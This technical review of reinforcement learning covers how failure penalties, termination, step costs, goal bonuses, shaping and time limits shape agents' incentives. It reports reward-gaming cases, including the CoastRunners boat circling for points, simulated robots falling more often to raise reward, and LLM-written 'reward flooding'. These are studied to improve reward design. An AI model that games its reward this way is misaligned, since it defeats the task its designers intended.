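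They also use a simulated satellite, which must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, to show how much the minimum failure penalty depends on the rest of the reward. With a reward of 1 only at the target orbit and γ = 0.6, any penalty above zero is enough. If the satellite instead receives 1 whenever it is near the right distance, regardless of its speed, the penalty has to be about 111, because the satellite could otherwise gain by passing through the rewarded zone on its way to an unavoidable failure. If the reward is reduced for speed and thrust, the failure penalty has to be about 136, because some safe states then have lower values than states where failure is unavoidable. A designer can therefore reduce the penalty needed by not rewarding the agent in states from which it can no longer recover.

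A penalty works less well if the designer is willing to accept some risk. In another example from Massiani and colleagues, the agent chooses between a safe action with no reward and a rewarded action that leads to failure. The agent always takes the rewarded action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions is equally good, so no penalty will reliably produce an agent that takes the rewarded action 10% of the time. Massiani and colleagues also expect penalties to harm performance in environments so random that no policy can rule out failure.

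Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, do allow for randomness, but they assume that there is no discounting, that every unsafe state ends the episode, and that the agent has to reach an ending eventually. Their threshold uses two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the longest expected time to an ending, over all starting states and all policies sure to reach one. The controllability C, which has nothing to do with the cost C above, measures how much the agent's choice of policy affects its chance of ending safely. It is 1 in their deterministic tasks and approaches 0 as chance takes over. They prove that the best policy makes an unsafe ending as unlikely as possible if the reward for that ending is below both r_min and

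(r_min − r_max) × D/C

With rewards between 0 and 1, D = 10, and C = 1, the penalty must exceed 10, as in the undiscounted column of the table. If C is 0.1, the penalty must exceed 100.

The paper also states that any smaller penalty makes the best policy unsafe, which is too strong. Suppose each step subtracts 0.1 from the return, reaching a goal two steps away adds 1, and entering an unsafe state one step away adds nothing. The best policy goes to the goal even without a penalty, although the formula gives a threshold of 2.2. The threshold is better read as a penalty large enough to guarantee safety in the worst case.

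D and C are hard to measure, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues have the agent estimate the penalty as it learns, by subtracting its highest value estimate so far from its lowest. They tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among hazards, with each collision ending the episode with a reward of −1. Standard algorithms, including two designed to respect safety constraints, learned risky routes that collected reward quickly and often ended in a collision. The estimated penalty greatly reduced the failure rate, though the robot earned less reward. In a separate grid world with lava, they tried fixed penalties from 0 to 5 and found that small ones left the agent unsafe and large ones slowed learning.

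All three sets of theorems describe the best policy, which a learning algorithm may not find. Massiani and colleagues point out that their analysis breaks down when a neural network estimates the values, because changing its estimate for an unsafe state can also change its estimates for safe ones. A sensible penalty is therefore only moderately above the threshold, although in theory any penalty above it would work.

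### What counts as a failure

The designer also has to decide which mishaps end the episode. Rudin and colleagues deducted a little reward when the robot knocked its knee, but ended the episode when it knocked its body, so it lost all later reward. Atari video games are a standard set of tests for reinforcement learning. Many of them give the player several lives, and some researchers have ended training episodes when the player loses a life, others when the player loses the game.

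The two rules create very different incentives. Suppose an agent has three lives, each lasting 500 steps, and earns 1 per step with γ = 0.99. If losing a life ends the episode, an agent that loses its first life at the outset loses its entire expected return of about 99. If the episode ends only when the game does, the agent continues with its second life. It misses 500 steps of reward, but they would have come 1,000 steps later, so their present value is only 0.004 and the agent has almost no reason to protect any life but its last.

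Ending the episode at each lost life fixes this, but it overstates the loss in a game where the player can score just as well with the next life. Wan and colleagues instead subtract 1 from the agent's reward for each lost life. They also reduce every score to −1, 0 or 1, so losing a life cancels the reward from one scoring event. Their agents start a new game when the last life is gone, and the rewards from that game count too.

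### Crashes that don't end the episode

Ending the episode makes little sense if the agent can recover from the crash and carry on, as the small racing car of Honda and colleagues usually can. Their method, ReBound, avoids the hidden collision penalty by treating the crash and the recovery as one long step. If the recovery takes n steps, the learning target is

r + γⁿ⁺¹V(s′)

where s′ is the state in which normal driving resumes. The reward r already includes an explicit penalty for the collision, proportional to the car's speed. ReBound also subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from every reward, a technique called reward centering, which removes a large constant that all the value estimates share.

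They compared this with termination and with a third approach that treats recovery as instantaneous. The table gives the average return and the share of test runs that ended in a crash on three simulated tracks. Each test run stopped at the first crash, so no method gained reward by driving on afterwards.

| How training treated a crash | LabTrack | Moscow Raceway | Oschersleben |
|---|---|---|---|
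| Termination | 52.9 (70%) | 136.3 (87%) | 161.9 (73%) |
| Instantaneous recovery | 11.1 (100%) | 84.5 (100%) | 52.7 (100%) |
| Actual recovery time, no reward centering | 47.4 (50%) | 130.6 (97%) | 83.9 (93%) |
| ReBound (actual recovery time and reward centering) | 139.7 (3%) | 234.8 (30%) | 220.7 (33%) |

When recovery cost no time, the car drove recklessly and crashed in every test. ReBound crashed much less often than termination did, even though termination punishes a crash more heavily. Honda and colleagues attribute this to how hard the values are to learn. Under termination, the true value drops almost to zero just before a crash. The neural network smoothed out this drop, so its estimates were least accurate where they mattered most. With recovery included, the value drops by only about a third, and the network fit it more closely.

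The third row shows that, without reward centering, counting the actual recovery time gave lower average returns than termination on all three tracks. Adding reward centering to termination didn't help either. Returns improved only when reward centering was combined with counting the actual recovery time, so these results don't show that removing the hidden penalty is enough by itself.

On a real track, the car trained with ReBound averaged 2.0 metres per second, against 1.4 for the car trained with termination, and its return was 68 against 4. Those figures come from a single training run of each method. When Honda and colleagues built ReBound into SAC instead, the return improved on two simulated tracks but fell from 256.5 to 186.8 on Oschersleben. They also assume that the car can always recover, so the method doesn't apply to a crash that wrecks the car.

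Wan and colleagues made a similar change for five simulated robots. A robot that falls or flips over still goes back to a starting position, but it receives a fixed penalty of 10, and the rewards after the reset count towards the return. This is a much smaller deterrent than termination. At γ = 0.99, a robot that earns 6 per step loses about 594 if a fall ends its episode. If the task continues, it loses 10 plus any difference in value between its current state and a fresh start.

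They trained four algorithms under both rules and ran each resulting policy for 10,000 steps of the continuing task. In 16 of the 20 combinations of robot and algorithm, the policy trained on the continuing task earned more reward per step on average, though some of the differences were within the noise. It often earned more by falling more. With SAC, the simulated humanoid earned 8.0 per step and needed about 164 resets after continuing training, compared with 6.2 per step and 1.4 resets after episodic training. If a fall is really only as bad as losing 10 units of reward, the first policy is better, but it would be a poor one for an expensive physical robot.

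The designer can make falls rarer by raising the reset cost. When Wan and colleagues raised it from 1 to 100, the humanoid trained with TD3 went from about 275 resets to 5.5, and its reward per step, not counting the reset cost, rose from 6.2 to 7.8. The new policy would therefore have been better at a cost of 1 too, but the algorithm hadn't found it at that cost. So besides specifying how bad a fall is, a higher reset cost can help the algorithm learn. On a four-legged robot, however, the higher cost reduced the reward per step for three of the four algorithms, and two of those three also needed more resets.

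In a further experiment, Wan and colleagues removed the automatic resets and gave the agent an extra action that set the probability of a reset on each step. In many cases the robots did about as well as before, but the humanoid did much worse with every algorithm. It can rarely get up after a fall, so the agent first had to learn which positions it couldn't recover from. One algorithm learned a policy that earned less than random actions did with automatic resets.

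## Ending the episode at the goal: step costs, goal bonuses and loitering

A failure penalty stops an agent from gaining by ending its episode too soon, but an agent can also gain by never ending it. If a robot earns reward for being near its goal and the episode ends when it arrives, the robot loses the reward it could have earned by waiting just outside. Staying near the goal for this reason is called loitering.

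### How large a goal bonus must be

Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 1 on every step it spends close to its destination. On the step when it arrives, it earns a bonus B instead, and the episode ends. At γ = 0.99, waiting nearby forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so arriving is better only if B exceeds 100. The same threshold applies to a short delay, because waiting one step and then arriving is worth 1 + 0.99B, which is more than B whenever B is below 100.

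Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat give the general rule in *Reward function and initial values* for a task in which every step earns the same reward r until the agent reaches the goal. The goal reward must exceed r/(1 − γ). If it is smaller, the best policy steers the agent away from the goal when the agent is near it and has no preferred direction elsewhere.

A far-sighted agent needs a larger goal bonus because it gives more weight to the future reward it would lose by ending the episode. For r = 1, the threshold is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. Failure penalties, by contrast, must be larger for a short-sighted agent.

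Without discounting, the threshold depends on the time left. If k steps remain, waiting out the episode earns k, so the bonus must exceed k for arriving now to beat never arriving. Even a bonus that large doesn't make the robot hurry. With 100 steps left and a bonus of 150, arriving at once earns 150, but waiting for 99 steps and arriving on the last one earns 249. A robot that can tell how much time is left will therefore loiter until the final step, however large the bonus is.

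Removing the reason for loitering is usually easier than outweighing it with a larger goal bonus. One way is to keep the reward near the goal at or below zero. A robot that loses 0.05 per step when it is close and more when it is far away still has a reason to approach, and arriving avoids a further loss of up to 5 at γ = 0.99. Another way is to let the episode continue after the robot arrives, so that it keeps earning 1 per step at the goal.

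### CoastRunners

The best-known case of an agent that scored higher by not finishing comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, and used it as the reward for a reinforcement learning agent.

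The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle, timing each lap to knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It scored more this way than it could have by completing the course normally, and on average 20% more than human players.

The 20% figure compares the boat with people, who mostly try to finish. OpenAI doesn't report how much more the boat scored than it would have by completing the course, or how a run ended. The case is good evidence that a renewable reward can be worth more than finishing, but it doesn't show how much reward the boat would lose because the race ended and how much because it left the lagoon.

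### A reward at the goal or a cost on every step

A designer who wants an agent to reach a goal quickly has two classic options, neither of which pays for loitering. The agent can receive 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, or it can receive −1 on every step until it arrives. If the agent arrives on step d, its return is

- with the goal reward: γᵈ⁻¹
- with the step cost: −(1 − γᵈ)/(1 − γ)

A step cost of 1 and a goal bonus of 1 rank all policies the same way at γ = 0.99, as the two versions of the pole-balancing task do, because the step-cost return always equals 99 times the goal-bonus return minus 100. Without discounting, only the step cost still favours a shorter route.

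Even with discounting, the two tasks can lead to very different exploration. Consider Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a value estimate for every action in every state and usually takes the action with the highest one. The estimates often start at 0. With a goal reward, they stay at 0 until the agent first reaches the goal, so until then the agent can only choose at random. With a step cost, trying an action lowers its estimate below 0. An untried action in the same state then has a higher estimate, so the agent tries that one next.

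Choosing actions at random can be impractical even in a small environment. For example, each room in a row might have one door to the next room and one back to the first. If the goal is 20 doors away, an agent choosing at random has to pick the right door 20 times in a row, which takes about 2.1 million steps on average.

Earlier researchers had concluded from cases like this that learning to reach a goal without prior knowledge could take exponentially many steps. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) prove that either adding a cost for each action or changing the initial estimates is enough to avoid this. In the worst case, Q-learning with a step cost and zero initial estimates needs a number of steps proportional to n³, where n is the number of states. The result assumes that actions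 have predictable effects and that the agent can reach any state from any other.

Koenig and Simmons show in *Exploration with and without a Map* that no algorithm that starts without knowledge of the environment has a better worst case in this sense. They give an environment in which any such algorithm can need (n³ − n)/6 steps, or 166,650 steps for 100 states. An agent that also builds a map can still do much better in other environments. In another of their examples, by their formulas for 101 states, Q-learning can need at least 62,475 steps, while a version with a map needs at most 3,974.

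Matignon and colleagues explain why changing the reward and changing the initial estimates have the same effect. Both change how the initial estimate compares with r/(1 − γ), the value of earning r forever. If the initial estimate is higher, each visit to a state lowers its estimate, so the agent prefers states it has visited less. If it is equal, the agent moves at random. If it is lower, the agent prefers familiar states and ends up "moving round in circles". With a step cost of 1 and γ = 0.9, r/(1 − γ) is −10, so an initial estimate of 0 is optimistic. With a reward of 1 per step, r/(1 − γ) is +10, so 0 is pessimistic. A positive reward on every step can therefore keep an agent from finding the goal, as well as give it a reason not to finish.

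The two tasks are equivalent apart from the agent's initial value estimates. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding a potential-based shaping reward has the same effect on learning as raising each initial estimate by that state's potential. At γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 per step with initial estimates of 0 is equivalent to a goal reward of 99 with initial estimates of 100. Since no policy can earn more than 99, the agent overestimates every action it hasn't tried.

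Optimistic initial estimates can also make an agent explore for too long. Matignon and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze of 20 by 20 squares, with a reward of 1 at the cheese. Higher initial estimates helped the mouse find the cheese sooner in early trials, but in later trials it took longer than a mouse whose estimates had started at 0, because it was still exploring. These results also come from agents that store a separate estimate for each state and action in a table. In a neural network, lowering the estimate for one state can lower it for states the agent has never visited, which weakens the effect of the initial optimism.

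### Minimum-time tasks on real robots

Many designers avoid a plain step cost because they expect the agent to learn too little from a reward that never changes. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this belief in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*. They call a task "minimum-time" if the agent receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the goal and the episode ends.

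They began with a simulated arm with two joints that has to bring its fingertip to a target, and compared three versions of the task:

- minimum-time, where the episode ends once the fingertip is in the target and almost still
- a guiding reward, equal to minus the distance from the target, or +1 inside it
- a contact reward of +1 inside the target and 0 outside

Episodes with the guiding and contact rewards always lasted 1,000 steps, so the arm lost nothing by entering the target and had an incentive to stay there.

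Learning was fastest with the guiding reward, and slowest and most erratic with the minimum-time version. After training, however, the minimum-time policies reached the target about three times as fast when it was large and twice as fast when it was small, and they stayed inside it for longer. Even when Vasan and colleagues scored all the policies with the guiding reward, the minimum-time ones did about as well as the others on the large target and better on the small one.

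The versions differed in more than their reward. Only the minimum-time version required the fingertip to come almost to rest, which probably helps explain why its policies stayed on the target. The results therefore support the combination of step cost, termination and stopping condition, not the step cost alone.

A minimum-time agent can learn only if it sometimes reaches the goal by accident, and the time limit affects how often that happens. A randomly moving arm rarely reaches the target before the reset if the limit is too short, and it can spend thousands of steps stuck in a useless position if the limit is too long. Vasan and colleagues counted how often an untrained policy reached the goal in 20,000 steps under different limits. In simulation, the limits that let it reach the goal more often also led to better learning.

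As a rule of thumb, they look for at least 10 accidental successes in 20,000 steps. Their algorithm learns from random batches of 256 past steps, so at that rate about one batch in eight contains an arrival at the goal. They then used the rule to choose time limits for four real robots that learned from camera images:

| Robot and goal | Time limit | Accidental successes in 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
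| Franka arm, bean bag on a table | 3 s | 12.6 |
| Franka arm, bean bag on a table | 6 s | 13.0 |
| Franka arm, bean bag on a table | 30 s | 7.8 |
| UR5 arm, red shape on a screen | 6 s | 14.4 |
| Create wheeled robot, green sticky note | 15 s | 18.8 |
| Vector wheeled robot, its charger | 30 s | 11 |

All four robots learned their tasks, with about one to four and a half hours of movement per run. On the two arms, the minimum-time policies were slightly faster than policies trained with a guiding reward. Nearly all these settings passed the threshold, so the evidence that learning fails when accidental successes are too rare comes mainly from simulation.

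When the robot reached the time limit, it moved to a new starting position, but the goal stayed the same and the step costs kept adding up, along with a penalty for the reset. With a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, a robot that ran out of time three times and then reached the goal in 25 steps had a return of −385. Because the episode ended only at the goal, the designers could change the limit without changing the task. Vasan and colleagues recommend tuning it like any other setting of the learning algorithm.

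### When a crash also ends the episode

A step cost gives the agent a reason to reach the goal only if every other way of ending the episode carries a larger total penalty. Bewley and colleagues could safely use negative rewards for their landing task because ending the episode usually meant success, but in many tasks a crash also ends the episode.

Take a drone that loses 0.1 per second for up to 20 seconds, loses a further 1 if it crashes, and gains 10 if it reaches its goal. Ignore discounting, and suppose that a full attempt takes 20 seconds whether or not it succeeds. If the drone succeeds with probability p and otherwise runs out of time, its expected return is

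10p − 0.1 × 20 = 10p − 2

Crashing at once returns −1, so trying is better only if p is above 10%. If every failed attempt also ends in a crash after 20 seconds, the expected return is 11p − 3, and p must be above about 18%.

An untrained drone may succeed less than 1% of the time, so at first it does better by crashing. It then gets no practice at flying to the goal, and its chance of success stays too low to make trying worthwhile. The drone may therefore never learn to fly to the goal, even though that is the best policy for a skilled drone.

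For attempts that end by running out of time, the break-even probability is

p = (cT − P)/B

where c is the cost per second, T the length of an attempt, P the crash penalty and B the goal bonus. Raising the goal bonus from 10 to 100 lowers the break-even point from 10% to 1%, which may still be too high for a beginner. Raising the crash penalty to 2, or halving the step cost, lowers it to 0. The crash penalty should therefore be at least as large as the step costs that a crash lets the agent avoid.

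The designer can also penalize a crashed drone for the time it had left. A crash after t seconds would then add a penalty of 1 + 0.1 × (20 − t) to the time penalty already accumulated, giving a total reward of −3 whenever the crash happened. Waiting until the time limit gives −2, so crashing is always worse than waiting.

### Potential-based shaping at the end of an episode

Potential-based shaping lets a designer reward progress towards a goal without encouraging the agent to loiter. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move, where the potential Φ is usually higher near the goal. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that such additions preserve the best policy, and that any other kind of added reward can change it unless one assumes more about the task.

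Researchers have also traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to shaping rewards that are not potential-based. DeepMind (2020) gives CoastRunners as an example, treating the points for hitting targets as such a reward. With a potential-based reward and no discounting, a boat that circled back to its starting point would earn a net shaping reward of zero.

The guarantee depends on what happens at the end of the episode. Suppose a robot crosses three squares with potentials of 10, 20 and 30 and then enters the goal, which ends the episode. If the goal's potential is 0 and there is no discounting, the shaping rewards for the three moves are +10, +10 and −30. The final deduction cancels the 20 the robot received for approaching the goal and also subtracts the first square's potential of 10.

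With discounting, a robot that never finishes loses the same total shaping reward as one that finishes, but over many steps. At γ = 0.99, standing on the last square earns 0.99 × 30 − 30 = −0.3 per step, which adds up to a discounted total of −30 over an endless future. The shaping reward therefore favours neither finishing nor waiting, so the better choice depends only on the original reward. If the designer gave the goal a potential of 40 instead of zero, finishing would carry a hidden bonus of 0.99 × 40 = 39.6.

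Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out what remains once the intermediate terms cancel in an episode that ends in state s_N after N steps:

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent's actions come after the starting state, so they can't affect Φ(s₀), but they can affect when and where the episode ends. The term γᴺΦ(s_N) can therefore change the agent's best policy unless every terminal state has a potential of 0.

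His example has two endings. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. Starting from a state with a potential of 0, the agent should choose the second. At γ = 0.99, however, the shaped rewards are 990 for the first ending and 109.9 for the second. The agent makes the wrong choice at any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

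Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last move. This only shifts the error back by one step, since the states just before the two endings can also have different potentials. Ng and colleagues had required the shaping reward to be zero in goal states when there is no discounting, but Grześ points out that this leaves the potential of those states unspecified, and that potential affects the reward for moving into them.

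The rule also applies to episodes that end in failure. If the potential rises towards the goal and a crash state keeps the potential of its location, the agent receives a hidden bonus for crashing near the goal.

Grześ applies the same rule to an episode that stops at a step limit. The last state's potential should be 0 in that episode, even if the state keeps its normal potential in episodes that pass through it. This is correct when the learning algorithm assumes zero return after the cut-off. If the algorithm treats the cut-off as a truncation and bootstraps from the last state, that state has to keep its potential.

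For example, suppose the state before a cut-off and the state after it both have a potential of 30. The final move earns nothing by itself, and the future after the cut-off is worth 50 without shaping. The agent learns values that include the shaping, so its estimate of that future is 50 − 30 = 20. At γ = 0.99, the learning target for the final move is:

| Treatment of the cut-off | Potential kept at 30 | Potential set to 0 |
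|---|---|---|
| Truncation, with bootstrapping | 19.5 (correct) | −10.2 (too low) |
| Termination, future worth zero | −0.3 (too high) | −30 (correct) |

Both errors equal the discounted potential of the last state, 29.7. Setting the potential to 0 while bootstrapping subtracts it twice, which penalises the agent for being close to the goal when time runs out. Keeping the potential at a termination rewards the agent for being close to the goal, whether or not it would have got there.

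### Rewards written by language models

Designers have begun to use large language models to write reward functions, and these functions can also reward delay. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a language model write extra rewards for small grid worlds in which an agent might have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One of the two most common faults in the model's first attempts was "reward flooding", in which the agent accumulates extra rewards without completing the task.

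A one-time bonus of 0.2 for picking up the key is small next to a goal reward of 1. But if the agent receives the bonus on every step while it holds the key, then at γ = 0.99 holding the key forever yields a discounted return of 20. Wang and colleagues warn that repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending. They base this on shaping theory and did not measure the effect on episode length. A one-time bonus avoids the accumulation, although it can still change which route the agent prefers.

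Their remedy is to train an agent briefly, check for warning signs and ask the language model to revise its code. One sign is an average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20%, which suggests the agent is collecting bonuses instead of finishing. On a task with a key and a door in an 8-by-8 grid, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without extra rewards and 97.6% with the revised ones. On a task with a corridor, revising the first version of the code raised the success rate from 31.2% to 86.7%.

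Much of that improvement may come from warning the language model about common faults, whether or not it sees the results of a trial run. Wang and colleagues gave three language models the same warnings before their first attempt, then compared the first attempts with the revised rewards. None of the six comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple tests.

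## When the time limit is part of the task

Some tasks end at a fixed time regardless of what the agent does. A football match, for example, stops after its allotted minutes, and nothing the players do afterwards affects the score. The best action can depend on how much time is left, so an agent that can't observe this may be unable to learn the best policy.

### A timed match

McMillen and Veloso (2007), in *Thresholded Rewards*, worked out the best tactics for a simplified game of robot football. On each of 120 steps, the team chooses one of three plays:

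| Play | Chance of scoring | Chance of conceding | Average change in goal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Offensive | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |
| Defensive | 1% | 2% | −0.01 |

The only reward in this game comes at the end, and it is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The balanced play gives the best average goal difference, but it is not always the best choice under this reward. If a team is a goal behind with one step left, the offensive play raises its chance of equalising from 5% to 25%, and conceding again would not lower its reward, because a loss by any margin is worth −1. A team that is a goal ahead at that point should defend, which cuts the chance of an equaliser from 5% to 2%.

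Working backwards from the last step gives the best play for every score and remaining time. A team that follows this policy wins about 50% of its matches and loses 35%. If it always chooses the balanced play, it wins 44.2% and loses the same share.

McMillen and Veloso also generated 5,000 random games in which the team was less likely to score than its opponent, whichever play it chose. Maximising the goal difference gave an average result of −0.07, while taking the score and the clock into account gave +0.20. In all these games, the team knew the exact probabilities and the opponent never changed its tactics.

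### Why the clock belongs to the state

A state should include everything that affects what can happen next. If an episode always ends at step T, the remaining time determines whether there is a next step, so it belongs in the state. Pardo and colleagues describe a timed task as a stack of T copies of the environment. Each action moves the agent to the next copy, and an action in the last copy ends the episode. An agent that doesn't observe the remaining time can't tell the copies apart, so states with different values look identical to it, a problem known as state aliasing.

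Suppose an agent earns 1 per step by standing still for 100 steps, with γ = 0.99. The true value is 63.4 at the start and 1 on the last step, but the agent observes the same thing throughout. The ending therefore looks like a random event with a probability of 1/100 on each step, or 1/T for a limit of T steps. Bootstrapping gives a single estimate of about 50, which is too low at the start and far too high near the end. The estimate is also higher than the average of the true values, about 37, because every update before the last uses the same value for the next step as for the current one.

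This apparent risk depends on the agent's own behaviour. If the agent always leaves the starting state on the first step and never returns, no episode ends there, and the apparent risk is 0. The agent's old data therefore become misleading as its policy changes, even though the environment stays the same.

Pardo and colleagues credit Harada's *Reinforcement Learning with Time* (1997) with first demonstrating in reinforcement learning that time matters in tasks with a time limit, which was already well established in control theory. Harada focused on efficiency. A designer can add the time to the state and run an ordinary learning algorithm, but the algorithm then ignores what is already known about the environment. For example, if a move has the same effect at every time step, the agent shouldn't have to learn that effect separately for each of the T steps. Pardo and colleagues still add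 the remaining time to the agent's input, because this also works when the rewards or the effects of actions change over time.

### The Last Moment problem

The simplest example from Pardo and colleagues has two states. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B has no exit, and every further step there costs 1. If the agent jumps with k steps left, counting the jump itself, its undiscounted return is

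1 − (k − 1) = 2 − k

In a 10-step episode, jumping on the first step returns −8, jumping on the ninth returns 0, and jumping on the tenth returns +1. The best policy is therefore to stay for nine steps and jump on the last. An agent that observes the remaining time can learn this because it has a separate value estimate for A at each remaining time.

An agent without a clock must treat A the same way on every step. Always jumping returns −8 and always staying returns 0, so it learns to stay. Pardo and colleagues say that staying is the best such an agent can do whenever T is above 1. This is true for episodes of three or more steps, but in a two-step episode, jumping with a probability of one half on each step returns 0.25 on average, a quarter of what the agent could earn with a clock.

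### Risk in the Queue of Cars

In the Queue of Cars problem, also from Pardo and colleagues, the agent drives behind a slow line of traffic and has to reach an exit nine slots ahead before time runs out. Staying in the queue gives the car a 50% chance of moving forward one slot. Overtaking raises that chance to 80%, but carries a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit.

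With 30 steps, a driver who always stays in the queue reaches the exit 99% of the time, and one who always overtakes reaches it about 35% of the time. With only nine steps, the car has to advance on every step. Staying in the queue then succeeds 0.2% of the time, and overtaking succeeds 13% of the time.

The best choice can change from one step to the next. If the agent is one slot from the exit with one step left, it should overtake, because that succeeds 80% of the time, while staying in the queue succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps left, it should stay in the queue first and overtake only if the car hasn't moved, which succeeds 90% of the time. Overtaking immediately, and again if necessary, succeeds 88% of the time.

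Pardo and colleagues trained agents on this problem with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm. Agents that received the remaining time as an input learned to adjust their risk to both the remaining time and the distance. Without that input, they could learn only a fixed mixture of the two actions for each slot, and the mixture depended on the random seed.

### Tests on simulated robots

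Pardo and colleagues compared PPO with a version that received one extra input, a number for the remaining time. They trained both versions on 19 standard control tasks, using the same 10 random seeds. Episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps, except in one task with a limit of 50.

At γ = 0.99, the versions with and without a clock often improved at the same rate at first, but the one without later plateaued, for example on the two-legged Walker2D and a humanoid. Early in training, the robots fell long before the limit, so the clock hardly mattered. As they improved, more episodes ran to the limit, and states that looked the same began to give different returns.

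Training without the clock often diverged at γ = 1. Discounting matters here because it makes values depend less on the time left. If a robot earns 1 per step, its value at γ = 0.99 is almost 100 with 1,000 steps left and still 99.3 with 500 left, so the estimates conflict mainly towards the end of the episode. Without discounting, the two values are 1,000 and 500.

### The Hopper's final dive

Pardo and colleagues trained agents on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with a limit of 300 steps. An agent that received the remaining time as an input learned to hop forward efficiently and then dive forward just before the end, which they call a "photo finish". Without this input, the agent didn't learn to dive, and at γ = 1 it learned to stay in place and collect the survival bonus.

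The dive is correct if the task is to earn as much reward as possible in 300 steps, because the fall comes too late to reduce the total. If the robot has to keep going, the fall deprives it of all the reward it could still have earned by hopping.

The scores on the 19 tasks also count only the reward earned before the limit, so a robot can raise its score with a movement that would be disastrous one step later. These scores are good evidence that a clock helps when the limit is part of the task, but a robot meant to walk indefinitely needs bootstrapping at the cut-off instead.

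### Why agents without a clock often do well enough

Many agents perform well without seeing the time, and Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons. The limit may be so long that episodes rarely reach it, as with the five-minute limit in Atari games. The observations may contain clues to the time, such as how far a robot has travelled. The agent may seldom meet the same state at different times. A low discount factor reduces the conflict between estimates. An agent that remembers earlier observations may also be able to work out roughly how much time has passed.

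If every episode starts from the same state and the environment is deterministic, an agent that observes the remaining time can learn a timed sequence of actions and ignore its other observations. SB3-Contrib's *Gym Wrappers* documents a tool that adds the remaining time to an agent's observations. The tool has a test mode that fixes the time at zero to check whether the agent has memorised such a sequence.

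### Robots with a deadline

Designers also use time limits to give a robot more freedom. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to reach a target within six seconds. The robot observed the remaining time. It received the reward for being near the target only in the last second, so it could slow down or take a detour without losing any of that reward.

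When this reward window was too short, the robot learned to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment, which would make a real robot crash. A longer window forced it to stop at the target in a stable position.

Discounting also taught the robot to wait and then sprint. The reward came at the end regardless of when the robot moved, but penalties for effort counted for less the later they came. Rudin and colleagues corrected this with a small penalty for standing still far from the target.

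The resulting robot crossed gaps of up to 1.2 metres with 95% reliability in simulation. A version that received the same position reward throughout the episode managed 0.65 metres, and one trained to follow velocity commands managed 0.15 metres. Rudin and colleagues didn't tune the version rewarded throughout any further, so its result may understate what that approach can do.

They also made the trained robot walk continuously by keeping the target three metres ahead and holding the time input constant. A smaller time input made the robot walk faster. *ANYmal Parkour* (2023) builds on the same idea. Its navigation policy chooses both a nearby target and the time allowed to reach it, then passes them to a second policy that controls the legs.

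In *Spatiotemporal Agility*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave a four-legged robot the predicted landing point of a thrown ball and the time until it landed. In real trials, the ball hit the robot's basket or its rim in more than 60% of throws at every distance, compared with 25% to 52% for a robot following velocity commands. The two robots also differed in other ways, and Zhu and colleagues note that they did not isolate the effect of knowing the time.

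### Rewards that contain the clock

Time can also enter the reward itself. MiniGrid, a popular set of small grid worlds, gives no reward for failure and the following reward for success, according to Farama Foundation's *Empty*:

1 − 0.9 × (steps used / maximum steps)

*Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) gives an example with a limit of 640 steps. Reaching the goal in 18 steps earns a reward of 0.9747, and reaching it in 28 earns 0.9606, so ten extra steps reduce the reward by only 0.014. Discounting usually creates much more time pressure. At γ = 0.99, the two rewards are worth 0.82 and 0.73 at the start of the episode.

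The standard observation contains no clock, so the same final move from the same observation can earn different rewards. In an empty room this mostly adds noise, because the shortest route is best however much time is left. *Topological Experience Replay* (2022) still replaces the formula with −1 on each ordinary step and a large reward at the goal, because the original reward depends on history that the state doesn't show.

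*A Reward-Petri-Net Interpretation of Temporal Behavior Trees* (2026) instead spreads MiniGrid's deduction over the episode, subtracting 0.9/(maximum steps) on every step. Without discounting, the total deduction for a success is the same as before, but a failed episode that runs to the limit loses 0.9 instead of nothing. For more complicated timing rules, Roy, Majumdar and colleagues propose timed reward machines in *About Time* (2025). These let a designer write timing constraints into the reward and let the learning algorithm take them into account.

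A time penalty in the reward can also change how much risk is worth taking. In MiniWoB++, a set of small tasks in a web browser, the original reward multiplies any positive score by the fraction of time left, as Farama Foundation's *Reward* explains. Suppose a wrong answer scores −1. An immediate answer that is right 70% of the time then earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, while using half the time to raise the accuracy to 90% earns only 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35. Most published work has used a version of the reward without the time penalty.

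*Timely Machine* (2026) tells a language model its time limit and gives a successful answer within that limit a bonus that rises with the time used. The bonus reaches 71% of its maximum at half the limit and 99% at nine tenths, so using the last tenth adds almost nothing. If the model exceeds the limit, it receives no reward.

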